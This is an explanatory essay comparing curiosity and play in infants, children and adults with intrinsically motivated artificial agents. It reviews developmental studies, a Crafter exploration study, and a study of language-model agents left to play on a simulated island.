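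Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, separated surprise from learning. Eight-month-olds watched a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then reappear in one of four places. In each sequence, one place was the most likely, with a probability of 100%, 80% or 60%. The researchers calculated the information gain from each reappearance, meaning how much it should change an ideal learner's beliefs. de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, illustrate the calculation with an example in which each place starts with a 25% chance. After the shape has appeared once in the top left corner, the learner might put that corner at 40% and the others at 20% each. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities gives an information gain of about 0.08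 bits.

Information gain shrinks as the learner settles on the right odds, even when individual events remain surprising. The twenty-first opening of the random box still carries about 1 bit of surprise but changes the learner's beliefs by only about a thousandth of a bit.

The infants looked longer at events that offered more information, and tended to look away once they had little left to learn from a sequence. Information gain predicted their attention better than surprise or predictability. De Boer and colleagues analysed a larger group that included many of the same infants. Information gain again predicted looking time and surprise did not, though infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable.

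Of the findings about infants, this one is closest to learning progress, the reward that guided the robot dog on its play mat. But the dog computed its own progress and acted on it, whereas the researchers computed the progress of an ideal learner and found that infants' looking followed it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the infants themselves keep track of. It also couldn't show how infants treat pure noise, because every sequence contained a pattern.

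### Toys that pass through walls

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, used small magic tricks to study 110 infants aged 11 months. In the first of four experiments, some infants saw a toy roll down a ramp towards a wall and, when a screen lifted, appear on the far side, as if it had passed through the wall. Others saw a toy go behind one screen and turn up behind another. Matching groups saw the same scenes with ordinary endings. All 40 infants in this experiment had ten seconds to look at the outcome.

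An experimenter then showed the infants that the toy made a noise, such as a squeak. In the test, that toy and a new one moved up and down together while the noise played. Infants who had learned that the first toy made the noise should look more at that toy, but only infants who had seen an impossible event did so.

Two further experiments ruled out simple explanations. In one, infants didn't turn to the toy when a different noise played in the test, so they weren't just staring at something odd. In the other, they didn't learn the sound of an unrelated toy that the experimenter introduced after the trick, so the surprise hadn't simply made them more alert.

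In the last experiment, another 40 infants could play for a minute with the toy they had just watched and a new one. They had no preference after an ordinary event, but chose the toy they had watched after an impossible one. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float in mid-air tended to drop it. There were only ten infants in each group, and the difference in dropping narrowly missed statistical significance on its own, but the overall pattern was much clearer.

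The infants might have been testing the toy, or just trying to repeat the trick. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether an explanation would satisfy infants. They repeated the wall trick with 46 infants. Those who saw the toy pass through the wall spent 3.8 seconds more with it than with a new toy, out of a possible 30, while the others had no preference. The researchers then showed 20 more infants the trick, and afterwards turned the wall round to reveal a large hole. These infants no longer preferred the toy. A repeat with another 20 gave a similar result, though the comparison with infants who had seen a solid wall was borderline.

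Perez and Feigenson do not think the hole merely distracted the infants, because infants looked at the solid wall for about as long as at the hole. The infants who studied the hole longest also most preferred the new toy, but time spent looking at a solid wall was not linked to toy preference.

A reward for prediction error behaves somewhat like this, since it fades once the agent's model can account for an event. But the agents in the maze and the Atari games needed a great deal of experience to reach that point, while the infants needed only one look at a hole. It is also hard to explain the infants' choice between banging and dropping a toy by prediction error alone, because a high error shows that the model is wrong but not whether to test the toy's solidity or its weight.

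All of this depends on infants noticing that something impossible has happened, but critics have long suspected that they notice only that something looks different. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at expected events with new visual details than at the scene they had grown used to. Both effects are modest, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations. One statistical test suggested that journals had favoured studies with strong surprise effects, but another found no sign of this.

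Surprise had a smaller effect on older infants, but the effect of visual novelty did not change with age. Novelty, but not surprise, had a larger effect in studies that repeated the opening scene until the infant lost interest. Infants therefore seem to have at least two reasons to look at something. Designers usually give curious agents only one, either unfamiliarity or prediction error.

### Preschoolers who pull things apart

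Older children can run something like an experiment. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, gave 64 children aged four and five a red box with two levers that made a toy duck and a straw puppet pop up. For a quarter of the children, the adult and child always pressed both levers together, so nobody could tell which lever moved which toy. The other children also saw each lever pressed alone. The adult then brought out a new yellow box and left the child with both boxes for a minute.

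Children who already knew how the levers worked mostly preferred the new yellow box or divided their time between the two boxes. Children who had only seen both levers pressed together spent more time on the old box, and 12 of these 16 pressed each lever separately at some point, which was enough to find out how the levers worked. An agent rewarded for novelty would have chosen the new box in both cases.

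A child who fiddles with a box for long enough will probably press the levers separately by accident, so doing this doesn't prove that the child was trying to find something out. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, therefore asked whether children single out the informative action when there is something to learn, or just play more. They showed 60 preschoolers a machine that lit up and played music when certain plastic beads touched it. One group saw four out of four beads work, and the others saw two out of four. Every child then received two pairs of beads that worked as pairs. One pair could be pulled apart, and the other was glued together.

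The value of an action can be calculated before taking it, as the expected information gain:

EIG(A) = Σ P(D | A) × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after seeing D)

Here A is an action and D is one of its possible results. Suppose that half of all beads work, and that a pair works if either of its beads does. A working pair then has three equally likely explanations: only the left bead works, only the right bead works, or both do. The uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Putting the whole pair on the machine again gives no new information. Trying the left bead alone produces music two times in three, which leaves two explanations, and silence one time in three, which leaves one. On average 0.67 bits of uncertainty remain, so the test provides 0.92 bits of information. If every bead seen so far has worked, there is almost nothing to find out.

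The children's play fitted this reasoning. When all the beads had worked, they rarely tested beads one at a time, but when only half had worked, they were more likely to pull the loose pair apart and test each bead. In a second experiment they had only a glued pair, which the adult had laid flat on the machine. Scientific American's *Preschool Kids Spontaneously Employ the Scientific Method* (2011) describes how some of them, without being shown, stood the pair on end to test one bead and then turned it over to test the other.

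Cook and colleagues avoid portraying children as little scientists. They expect children to mix informative actions with plenty of other play, and to lose the ability to choose informative actions when a problem has too many parts. Many of the children in the lever study were visitors to a science museum, which may attract unusually inquisitive families.

*Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses* (Siegel, Magid and colleagues, 2023) reports a related ability in 160 children, averaging five years and four months old. The children had to work out what was in a closed box from the sound it made when someone shook it. They could compare that sound with the sounds they imagined other contents would make, and their exploration depended on how easy the possibilities were to tell apart. A reward that comes only after an agent acts can't guide its first attempt in this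 way. The agent would have to predict what it was about to learn, as some systems that measure disagreement among models try to do.

Children also take risks to get information that adults pass up. In one task, trying an object could either win or lose points, and players who avoided anything that looked risky never discovered that their idea of the rule was wrong. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren tried more objects than adults did and learned the real rule better, even though they expected to lose points by exploring. Part of the difference lay in the evidence they collected, since children given the kind of evidence adults had gathered learned like adults, and vice versa. A player who only wants points, however, may do better by stopping exploration early.

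### Thousands of steps and no destination

Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded infants moving freely during play, whereas in experiments with levers and beads a researcher has hidden something for the child to find. Infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a figure of about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers learning to walk, which would take less than four hours at that rate. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments* used home videos filmed by parents and found that more experienced walkers fell less often.

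When researchers tracked where infants' walks ended, they found that infants most often stopped in the middle of the floor, not at a toy. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* recounts this finding and the researchers' explanation that infants cover so much ground that they keep coming across things to play with. Most of these walks don't seem to work like the behavior of an autotelic agent, which chooses a goal and checks whether it reached it. However, the robot arm of Forestier and colleagues discovered one joystick much as infants find toys, by waving about near another joystick.

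An infant whose walk ends in the middle of the floor may still have had a goal. The goal may have been to walk, or the infant may have forgotten it on the way. The same account reports that infants directed more of their behaviour at particular targets as they progressed from sitting to walking. Deliberate goals may therefore develop gradually out of movement without goals, whereas most autotelic agents choose goals from their first episode.

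### Making things harder for fun

Much of children's play looks like a waste of effort, which they should avoid if they explore only to gain information. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz studied this in four- and five-year-olds in *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023). Schulz had also worked on the lever and bead experiments, in which children's play looked efficient. In the new study, children fetched or found things efficiently when they had a practical reason to, but went to needless effort when the same kind of task was a game. They also recognised needless effort in other people as a sign of play.

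Chu and Schulz suggest that such habits may help learning in the long run, because a child who invents odd problems has to come up with new plans. Almost any action teaches a child something, so the information-gathering account can't explain why a child hops across a room just by pointing out that the child may learn about hopping. To explain a particular game, the account would have to predict which useless difficulty the child will choose, and none of the formulas for curiosity is designed to do that.

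PowerPlay is an especially poor match for children's play because it searches for the quickest new task. Steels's agents come closer because they raise the difficulty themselves, but they only adjust settings that their designer provided, while a child can invent a new game, such as pretending that the floor is lava.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, tried to describe what such invented rules contain. They asked people to make up single-player games, with a way of scoring, in a simulated room with objects such as balls and blocks. They then translated each game into a short program. A program for throwing balls into a bin, for example, would specify the starting setup, what counts as a throw, and how many points each ball earns. Running the program on a record of someone's play gives the score. Each program is a self-set task in the sense of Colas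 and colleagues, and can specify order, timing and conditions.

The researchers also trained a model to generate new programs. When its games were of the same general kinds as the human examples, human judges could not distinguish them from games made by people. The players were adults, though, and the model learned its standards from games they had made up. The work shows that a program can express much of human playfulness, but it does not explain why people find some games more tempting than others.

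### Does play cause later skill?

Some experiments show that children learn while they play. In *Learning Higher-Order Generalizations Through Free Play*, Sim and Xu (2017) let two- and three-year-olds play with toy machines that certain blocks activated. In four experiments, children who discovered for themselves how the machines worked applied the general rule to new machines about as well as children who had been shown how by an adult. The result is encouraging for self-directed learning, but the researchers had chosen toys with a rule worth finding, and they tested the children soon afterwards.

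Results from school science are less encouraging. Cook and colleagues cite studies in which pupils designed poor experiments and failed to anticipate what evidence would settle a question, and they acknowledge that education research has found evidence against the idea that children learn by doing. They suspect that these tasks had too many variables and that pupils' existing beliefs about subjects such as density interfered. If so, free exploration works best on small problems, and teaching matters more as problems grow.

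The evidence for effects that last years is weaker still. In *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, Lillard, Lerner and colleagues (2013) reviewed decades of research to assess whether pretending is essential to development, is one of several routes to the same skills, or simply accompanies other causes, such as attentive parents. Studies of language, storytelling and control of emotions could not distinguish between these possibilities. Studies of reasoning ruled out that pretending is essential, since children could improve in other ways. The reviewers found no convincing sign that pretending helps problem solving. Benefits for creativity and some other abilities failed to reappear when the experimenters did not know which children had been playing. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support strong claims about the unique importance of pretend play.

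The review covers pretending, not the kind of exploration that curious agents imitate, so it doesn't contradict Sim and Xu. But it shows how easily people can mistake a link between play and ability for cause and effect. Children who pretend a lot may have more time, more toys or more talkative parents, and any of these could help them at school.

De Boer and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 60 children aged three and a half who had watched the moving shapes at eight months. In the straight-line analysis they had registered in advance, they found no link between IQ and how closely an infant's looking had followed information gain. A more flexible model, which they chose before analysing the data, accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ, but the link was confined to the most curious third, a group of 20 children. They suggest that high curiosity may give children a boost while low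 curiosity does them no harm. This idea is worth testing again, but it is not yet well established because the sample was small and nearly all the children came from well-educated families.

Researchers can follow animals from early play into adulthood. Young meerkats wrestle a great deal, but in *Play Fighting Does Not Affect Subsequent Fighting Success in Wild Meerkats*, Lynda Sharpe (2005) found that those that had played more when young were no more likely to win fights as adults. Biologists had long supposed that play fighting trained them for real fights. A study of one species and one skill can't settle the matter for children, and play fighting could have other benefits, but the result shows the risk of inferring a purpose for play from what it looks like.

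A decisive test of whether play helps children learn would require raising some of them without it, which would be unethical. Researchers can run the equivalent experiment on an artificial agent by training one version with a free-play phase and another without, then giving both the same tasks. Agents are therefore better subjects than children for testing whether self-directed practice can help, although the results may not hold for children.

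### What a child has that an agent usually lacks

Children rarely play without help. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for them to point at one. An adult then demonstrated what either that object or the other one could do. Ten minutes later, the infants copied the demonstration significantly more often if it had involved the object they pointed at, even though they had watched both kinds equally closely. The adult taught the infants something new about objects they were curious about, whereas IMAGINE's simulated partner only comments on what its agent has done.

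Other people also affect what infants find surprising. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (Wu, Merrick and Gweon, 2024), an experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it before showing it to the infant. The 156 infants were 12 to 18 months old. If the experimenter seemed unimpressed, infants looked longer at an improbable colour than at a probable one. If the experimenter seemed surprised, the difference disappeared or reversed. An agent that computes surprise only from its own sensors lacks this source of information. Parents also smile and clap when a child takes a first step, so children at play can receive external rewards, which the curious agents in Doom and Atari did not.

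Infants also start with preferences and expectations. Kidd and colleagues mention a bias towards faces and speech, and say they deliberately used neutral boxes and toys. They think moderate surprise is one of several influences, and that stronger preferences can override it. Stahl and Feigenson's tricks worked because infants already expected walls to be solid, and the researchers think some of these expectations are present before learning begins. The nearest equivalent in an artificial agent is what its designers build in, such as the list of objects that Forestier's robot could track.

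What infants can learn keeps changing as their bodies grow. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes how crawling gives infants many new goals, because they no longer depend on others to carry them. The robot dog on the play mat, by contrast, had all its movements from the start. An infant's stages may depend as much on muscles and balance as on curiosity, so it is risky to treat similar stages in a robot as evidence of a shared mechanism.

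Sleep affects what infants remember. In *Timely Sleep Facilitates Declarative Memory Consolidation in Infants*, Seehagen, Konrad and colleagues (2015) taught 6- and 12-month-olds some simple actions with a puppet. Infants who napped for at least half an hour within about four hours of learning the actions remembered them, while those who did not nap showed no sign of remembering. Many artificial agents replay stored experience, which loosely resembles memory consolidation during sleep, but their designers decide when and how often they do it.

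Finally, mistakes have different consequences for children and machines. A toddler can fall 17 times in an hour and carry on, and an adult is usually close enough to prevent a serious accident. A simulated agent can fall any number of times because the program puts it back at the start, but a full-sized robot may break something. Many animals limit the danger by exploring in short trips from a home base. *Exploration in the Presence of Mother* describes how rats, mice and zebrafish explore a new place this way, taking longer trips as they get to know it. Young monkeys and chimpanzees make such trips too. A reward for surprise or learning progress includes no incentive for an agent to return to a home base.

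## Children, adults and artificial agents compared directly

An infant watching cartoon boxes and a robot dog biting toys may both be drawn to what they can learn, but their situations differ too much to show which explores better. A fair comparison needs an environment that both people and programs can explore. Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020), in *Exploring exploration*, noted that machine-learning researchers like to show videos of children exploring but find it hard to apply findings from developmental psychology to their agents. They proposed putting children and agents in the same environment and used three-dimensional mazes in DeepMind Lab, a platform for testing agents. A maze shows where an explorer goes but offers little to collect, build or use.

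### One game for children, adults and agents

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, used a game with more to do. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, a character walks around a grid, finds food and water, fights monsters and makes tools. Some activities depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, and needs the pickaxe to mine coal. When the character dies, the player starts again in a new world with nothing.

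The researchers showed each person a short video about the controller, but didn't mention an aim or a score. People had up to 20 minutes and could stop whenever they liked. The agents came in four kinds, with thirteen separately trained agents for each of the three rewards.

| Group | Reward | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|
| 24 adults | None from the researchers | Over 2,700 actions on average |
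| 26 children aged 8 to 12 | None from the researchers | Over 1,300 actions on average |
| NovelD agents | Internal, for crossing from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones | 1 million steps |
| APT agents | Internal, for spreading their time over varied states | 1 million steps |
| Reward agents | External, mainly 1 point for each achievement the first time it occurs in an episode | 1 million steps |
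| Random agents | None | No training |

An achievement is a milestone such as collecting a drink or making a pickaxe. The game recorded achievements, but neither the people nor the agents with internal rewards received any credit for them. The Reward agents, which earned points for achievements, served as a check that the training worked. If they had failed to reach achievements, poor results from the other agents would have been weak evidence about curiosity.

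People did have some hints about what mattered. The screen showed their health, food, water and energy, and the researchers added a "Game Over" message so that players would notice when their character died. Most people who see "Game Over" will try to stay alive next time, even if nobody has asked them to. Burda and colleagues, by contrast, had hidden the end of each game from their curious agents.

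### Who explored furthest

The study scored exploration in five ways. Two scores measured the share of achievements a player reached, one in an average episode and the other over the whole session. The breadth score measured how fully the player worked through the easier achievements before the harder ones, and the depth score measured how far the player got along a chain of dependent achievements. The fifth score was the share of the map the player visited.

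Adults did better than both internally rewarded agents, NovelD and APT, on all five scores, and better than children on all but breadth. Children visited more of the map than any of the agents. On the other four scores, they did about as well as NovelD and beat APT on all but breadth. The Reward agents matched the adults on achievements per episode, the score closest to what these agents were trained on. Random agents came last on almost every score, so the internal rewards helped.

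The NovelD agent explored about as well as a group of nine-year-olds, even though it started with no knowledge of the game, but it had roughly 770 times as many steps as the average child had actions. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, estimates that agents needed over 100 times as much interaction as people to perform similarly.

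People started with knowledge that the agents lacked, so neither figure measures how much better people are at exploring. A child who sees a tree and an axe already has a good idea of what to try. The researchers gave the agents some help by labelling each square, so an agent received "tree" as a category and did not have to recognise one from pixels. An agent could use the labels to distinguish trees from water, but not to learn that trees contain wood or that wood makes tools.

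The researchers found that familiarity with Minecraft made little difference to how well people did. The children scored lower than the adults, although 77% of the children had played it compared with 54% of the adults. General knowledge about tools, hunger and danger is harder to rule out as an explanation, because every eight-year-old has it.

Comparing adults with children is also difficult, because children took about half as many actions and so had fewer chances to reach anything new. In the preprint's plots of individual players, far more children than adults stopped early, including some who had been progressing very quickly. People in the study could get bored and leave, whereas each agent had to complete its million steps.

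The agents' results also depend on which part of their training the researchers examined. They took 25 episodes spread evenly across each agent's training, to match the 5 to 28 episodes that people played, so an agent's average includes episodes from when it had barely begun to learn. This is reasonable for comparing how players explore over time, but the average doesn't measure what the agents could do by the end of training.

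### Measuring variety, information and control

Lidayan and colleagues then asked whether players who explored well also did well on three quantities that designers use as internal rewards. They first simplified the game by defining a state as what the player was facing and carrying, plus any improvement in the player's health, food, water or energy, so two forests with differently placed trees counted as the same. They also left steps that only moved the character out of the calculation.

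Entropy measured the variety of states a player visited, using the share of time spent in each state as that state's probability. A player who divides their time equally among 16 states has an entropy of 4 bits, and a player who stays in one state has an entropy of 0.

Information gain measured how new the player's actions were. For each combination of action and state, the researchers credited the player with log(1 + N), where N was the number of times the player had taken that action in that state. With natural logarithms, the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. The researchers then divided the new credit from each episode by the number of actions. A player who tries ten new combinations once each averages 0.69, compared with 0.24 for repeating one new combination ten times.

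This formula only counts repetitions and, unlike the information gain in the infant studies, ignores what a player should have learned. Hitting a patch of grass for the first time therefore scores as much as making a first pickaxe, even if nothing happens to the grass.

The researchers calculated empowerment, the amount of information that actions can carry about the next state, from each player's own record of what had followed each action. For actions a player had not tried, they assumed that every outcome was equally likely. They then added up the empowerment of each state. The total therefore reflects only the control over the game that the player had discovered.

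Adults scored higher than all the trained agents on all three measures. APT agents had lower entropy than the other trained agents, even though their reward was based on entropy. This is probably because APT estimated entropy from its detailed view of the game, in which moving a tree one square to the left makes a new state. It could get reward for differences that the simplified measure did not count, much as a curious agent gets reward from a noisy television.

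### A finding that changed between versions

The study's main claim, about which of these quantities rise with exploration, has changed twice. An early abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration* (2023), reported that all three were consistently linked to human exploration. The 2025 preprint reported links with entropy and empowerment, but not with information gain. In the version *PNAS* published in November 2026, all three rise with adults' achievement scores. Entropy and empowerment also rise with children's scores, but information gain is only weakly linked to children's progress and not significantly linked to their overall achievements.

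The published paper again finds a link with information gain for adults but leaves it in doubt for children. The 2025 and 2026 versions have the same numbers of players and the same formula for information gain, so the change doesn't come from a larger sample or a new definition. Both versions treated a link as significant if one that strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Five scores, three measures and two groups give 30 possible comparisons, and with about 25 people in each group, a borderline link can easily fall on either side of that threshold. The evidence for entropy and empowerment is firmer because their links appeared in every version.

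Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children know less than adults about which actions will work, so they would try just as many things but fail more often. This fits the finding that information gain was the only measure on which children did not fall behind adults. It also fits the behaviour of the children who risked losing points to explore, although those children learned the rule better than adults did.

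The published paper goes further, claiming that empowerment appeared to drive human performance, but its evidence is a correlation, and the measures overlap with the scores. The contents of a player's bag are part of the state, so a player who makes a pickaxe enters states that a player without one cannot reach. Making things would therefore raise a player's entropy even if they cared only about making things.

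The Reward agents earned points for achievements and had no incentive to seek variety or control. Yet NovelD agents beat them only on information gain, not on entropy or empowerment. A researcher who saw only these three measures could easily conclude that the Reward agents were seeking control.

Better evidence would come from a choice that separates the possible motives, such as a game in which players must give up most of their control to explore the most varied area. Lidayan and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer, in which adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that made more reactions possible. The researchers did not train an empowerment-driven agent in Crafter because calculating empowerment at that scale takes too much computation, so it is unknown whether such an agent would explore more like a person.

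### Variety first, control later

In every group, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Players with high entropy also gained empowerment at an increasing rate. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the more useful guide early on, when there are many new states to find, and control later. A designer could try rewarding an agent for entropy first and empowerment afterwards.

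The idea is worth trying, but some of the pattern could come from how the two quantities add up. Suppose a player divides their time equally among the states they have found, and each state offers 2 bits of empowerment.

| States found | Entropy | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 bits | 32 bits |
| 32 | 5 bits | 64 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 128 bits |

If a player divides their time equally among states that offer equal control, doubling the number of states adds 1 bit of entropy but doubles total empowerment. If that player found new states at a steady pace, their entropy would flatten while their empowerment kept climbing, even if their goal never changed. Real players don't divide their time equally, and some states offer far more control than others, so this may not explain the whole pattern. But the same curves appeared in the Reward agents, whose reward never changed from variety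 to control. Average empowerment per state would be a better test, because it doesn't automatically grow as a player finds more states.

### What players said to themselves

Some players talked to themselves as they played. The researchers recorded those who consented and used the language model GPT-3.5 to pick out remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I wanna get the tree". They analysed only the 10 children and 12 adults who had made at least five remarks. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'. Questions made up 12 to 13% of remarks in both groups.

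Children who expressed goals more often also reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. The study found no such link for questions, or for goals in adults. The link in children is the study's most interesting result for a theory of agents that set their own goals, but also its least secure. Because there were only ten children, a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.95. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and they call the analysis exploratory.

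In the preprint, children who talked more had significantly higher empowerment, but in the published version, the amount of talking was not significantly linked to any of the measures or scores.

Saying a goal aloud might help a child stick to it. But a child who is doing well also has more to aim for, because goals such as mining coal only occur to children who have discovered that the game contains it. A keen child might also both talk more about goals and play better. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some children to name a goal before they act and comparing them with children who play as usual.

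The remarks also show how loosely the word "goal" can be used. GPT-3.5 classified one player's "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die" as a goal. The remark is a good example of curiosity, but unlike most goals of autotelic agents, it has no target state. None of the agents in the study set goals. They followed a reward from step to step, and Lidayan and colleagues leave the comparison with autotelic agents to later work.

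### Language models as explorers

Language models have some of the knowledge that the Crafter agents lacked, because they have learned from human writing. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compares them with adults on a version of the preschoolers' bead machine. Any working object sets off the machine under one kind of rule, while the other kind, called conjunctive, requires several working objects together.

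Conjunctive rules take more effort to find. If a machine responds only to a particular pair among four objects, testing each object alone gets no response and leaves all six pairs to try. Adults in earlier experiments often missed such rules, but most of those experiments only let them watch someone else's tests. Precup's participants did substantially better when they could choose their own tests, though they still needed more tests for conjunctive rules.

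Some of the best language models identified the right rule almost as well as people did, but they often explored less efficiently. So a model can draw sound conclusions from evidence but be worse at deciding what evidence to collect. Conjunctive rules were harder for the models, as they are for people. The experiment can't show what either group would do if left alone, because the researchers told everyone what to find out and let them choose only the tests.

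### Building an infant's curiosity into a network

The Crafter study provides little evidence about infants. The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12, but many of those under eight had trouble with the controller or the game, so the researchers analysed only children aged eight and older. To connect infant behaviour with machine learning, other researchers have built an idea from infant studies into a network.

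Haber and colleagues did this in 2018 in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*. Their simulated agent could move around and push the objects it saw. It had two networks:

1. A world-model learned to predict what would happen after each of the agent's actions.
2. A self-model learned to predict how wrong the world-model would be.

The agent favoured actions for which the self-model predicted a large error. "Self-aware" in the title refers only to the agent's ability to predict its own errors. At first, the agent had to learn how its view changed as it moved. Once it could predict those changes, it began to focus on objects, which were still hard to predict.

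The agent received no reward for looking at objects, so the experiment shows that an interest in objects can develop from a general preference for things that are hard to predict, though not that infants' interest develops this way. Objects were also the obvious source of unpredictability in the simple simulated world. If the room had contained a television showing random static, the same preference might have led the agent to watch the screen.

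In a 2026 study, Poli and colleagues tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explore (abstract in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, 2026). They then gave similar curiosity to recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves and so can hold information over time. During training, each network chose what to practise from 20 cognitive tasks and had to work within physical limits like those of a brain.

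The resulting networks resembled people in three ways. Their connections developed in a pattern like that of human synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Their final structure reproduced features of the adult brain. They could also handle new combinations of things they had learned, an ability called compositional generalisation. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity results from a complex brain and also helps to produce one.

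If this is right, the order in which a learner chooses its tasks can affect how its network is organised as well as how quickly it learns. That would substantially strengthen the case for letting agents direct their own practice. But the finding concerns the combined effect of task choice and physical limits, and the limits could account for much of the network's resemblance to a brain.

Showing that two ingredients are sufficient also doesn't establish that infants use them. Several processes could lead to the same final structure, and MindBlog likewise points out that matching selected properties of a brain doesn't show that infant brains develop by the same algorithm. The networks also had an easier choice than an infant does, because they picked from 20 tasks that researchers had prepared, while an infant first has to discover that there is something to practise.

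## Observations of language-model agents left without a task

The networks that Poli and colleagues trained could choose from 20 prepared tasks. In a study from October 2026, Cloos and colleagues instead let a coding assistant, a language-model program that normally writes software on request, control a body on a simulated island for thirty hours without giving it a task. Afterwards they gave the same agents ordinary scored tasks, so the study has evidence on both what such agents do without a task and whether that activity is useful.

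### The island and the instructions

Thirteen agents, all named Eko, ran separately on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and a column called the Spire, whose top was too high to reach with a single jump. Eko could walk, stop, jump, pick things up, put them down and throw them. It read a list of every object on the island, with its position, size, shape and colour, and typed its commands as text. It received no images. Throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes, a feature the researchers had hidden.

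Every hour, the researchers restarted the agent and returned the island to its original state, because agents that ran for several hours without a restart became less active and often fell into idle loops. Only a folder carried over, containing a log of events, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any notes and programs the agent had added.

Eko had no assigned goal, but its instructions encouraged it to try things and write down what it learned. They did not mention towers, games or drawings. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever Eko ended its turn, it received an automatic message to keep going and do whatever it wanted. A file named SOUL.md described Eko as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The knowledge file came with advice on keeping good notes, such as marking which claims Eko had tested and which were guesses.

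### Thirty hours alone

Agent 9 reached the Spire in its second hour. It had earlier recorded that it could not put the rock down, but it tried again at a greater height and succeeded. It then placed the rock on the platform below the Spire, stacked two cubes on top and jumped across. In the third hour it discovered that the rock makes cubes, and in the fourth it used 31 cubes to spell its name. In the fifth it threw the ring into the sea and laid out a heart as a memorial. Later it set the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop, and rolled the rock at ten cubes arranged like bowling pins. From hour 15 on it mostly laid patterns on the ground, including several constellations.

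The other agents started in the same conditions but behaved differently. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes how agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the sea, then built a memorial from four blocks, walked to each of its points and stood in the middle for the rest of the session. A few hours later it built a "temple" with an altar. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, the slowest in its final hour. Five of them used the rock as a step, and three stacked a column of cubes. Some agents spent time doing nothing, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

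Agent 12 never got onto a platform. It had tried jumping, measured a rise of about two centimetres, and recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. Later it added that climbing was a dead end and not worth the time. The other twelve agents had all recorded that a jump followed by a move command would carry them up. Agent 12 instead drew pictures, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat, in twenty-five consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it looked through its list of earlier pictures and chose a subject that was not on it.

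This is effectively a reward for novelty, though no formula calculates it. The agent's notes kept its drawings varied and also kept it on the ground for thirty hours.

It is less clear whether the agents kept finding new things. Agent 9 spent roughly the second half of its run on one kind of activity, though no two patterns were the same. But one agent confirmed an important discovery about throwing in hour 23. The researchers counted how many different activities each agent took up, but they used a fixed list, which limits how much variety the count can capture. The hourly reset may also have influenced what the agents did, since it put the stones back in their places and so prevented any building project that needed more than an hour.

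### Four signs of play

Calling this play requires a definition that doesn't depend on whether the agent is enjoying itself. The historian Johan Huizinga described play in 1938 as an activity with its own boundaries and fixed rules, which the players freely accept. In 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles. For example, golfers agree to use a club when they could carry the ball to the hole.

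Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist who studies animals, proposed five criteria for recognising play in 2005. The behaviour is not fully useful in the context where it occurs, the animal does it for its own sake, and it differs in form or timing from the serious version of the same behaviour. The animal also repeats it, but not rigidly, and does it when healthy and free from stress. The last criterion is difficult to apply to language-model agents because they cannot go hungry.

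Cloos and colleagues drew four signs from this literature and found all of them on the island:

1. **Rules and challenges of the agent's own.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to go round it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground, much like a child pretending that the floor is lava.
2. **Repetition with variation.** Agent 1 began with throwing a block and catching it. In later sessions it threw the block, walked away and came back in time to catch it, and later still it juggled several objects.
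3. **Make-believe.** Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand would be.
4. **Goals pursued for their own sake and held lightly.** Agent 10 also cancelled a juggling record of its own because it found that the record was not genuine.

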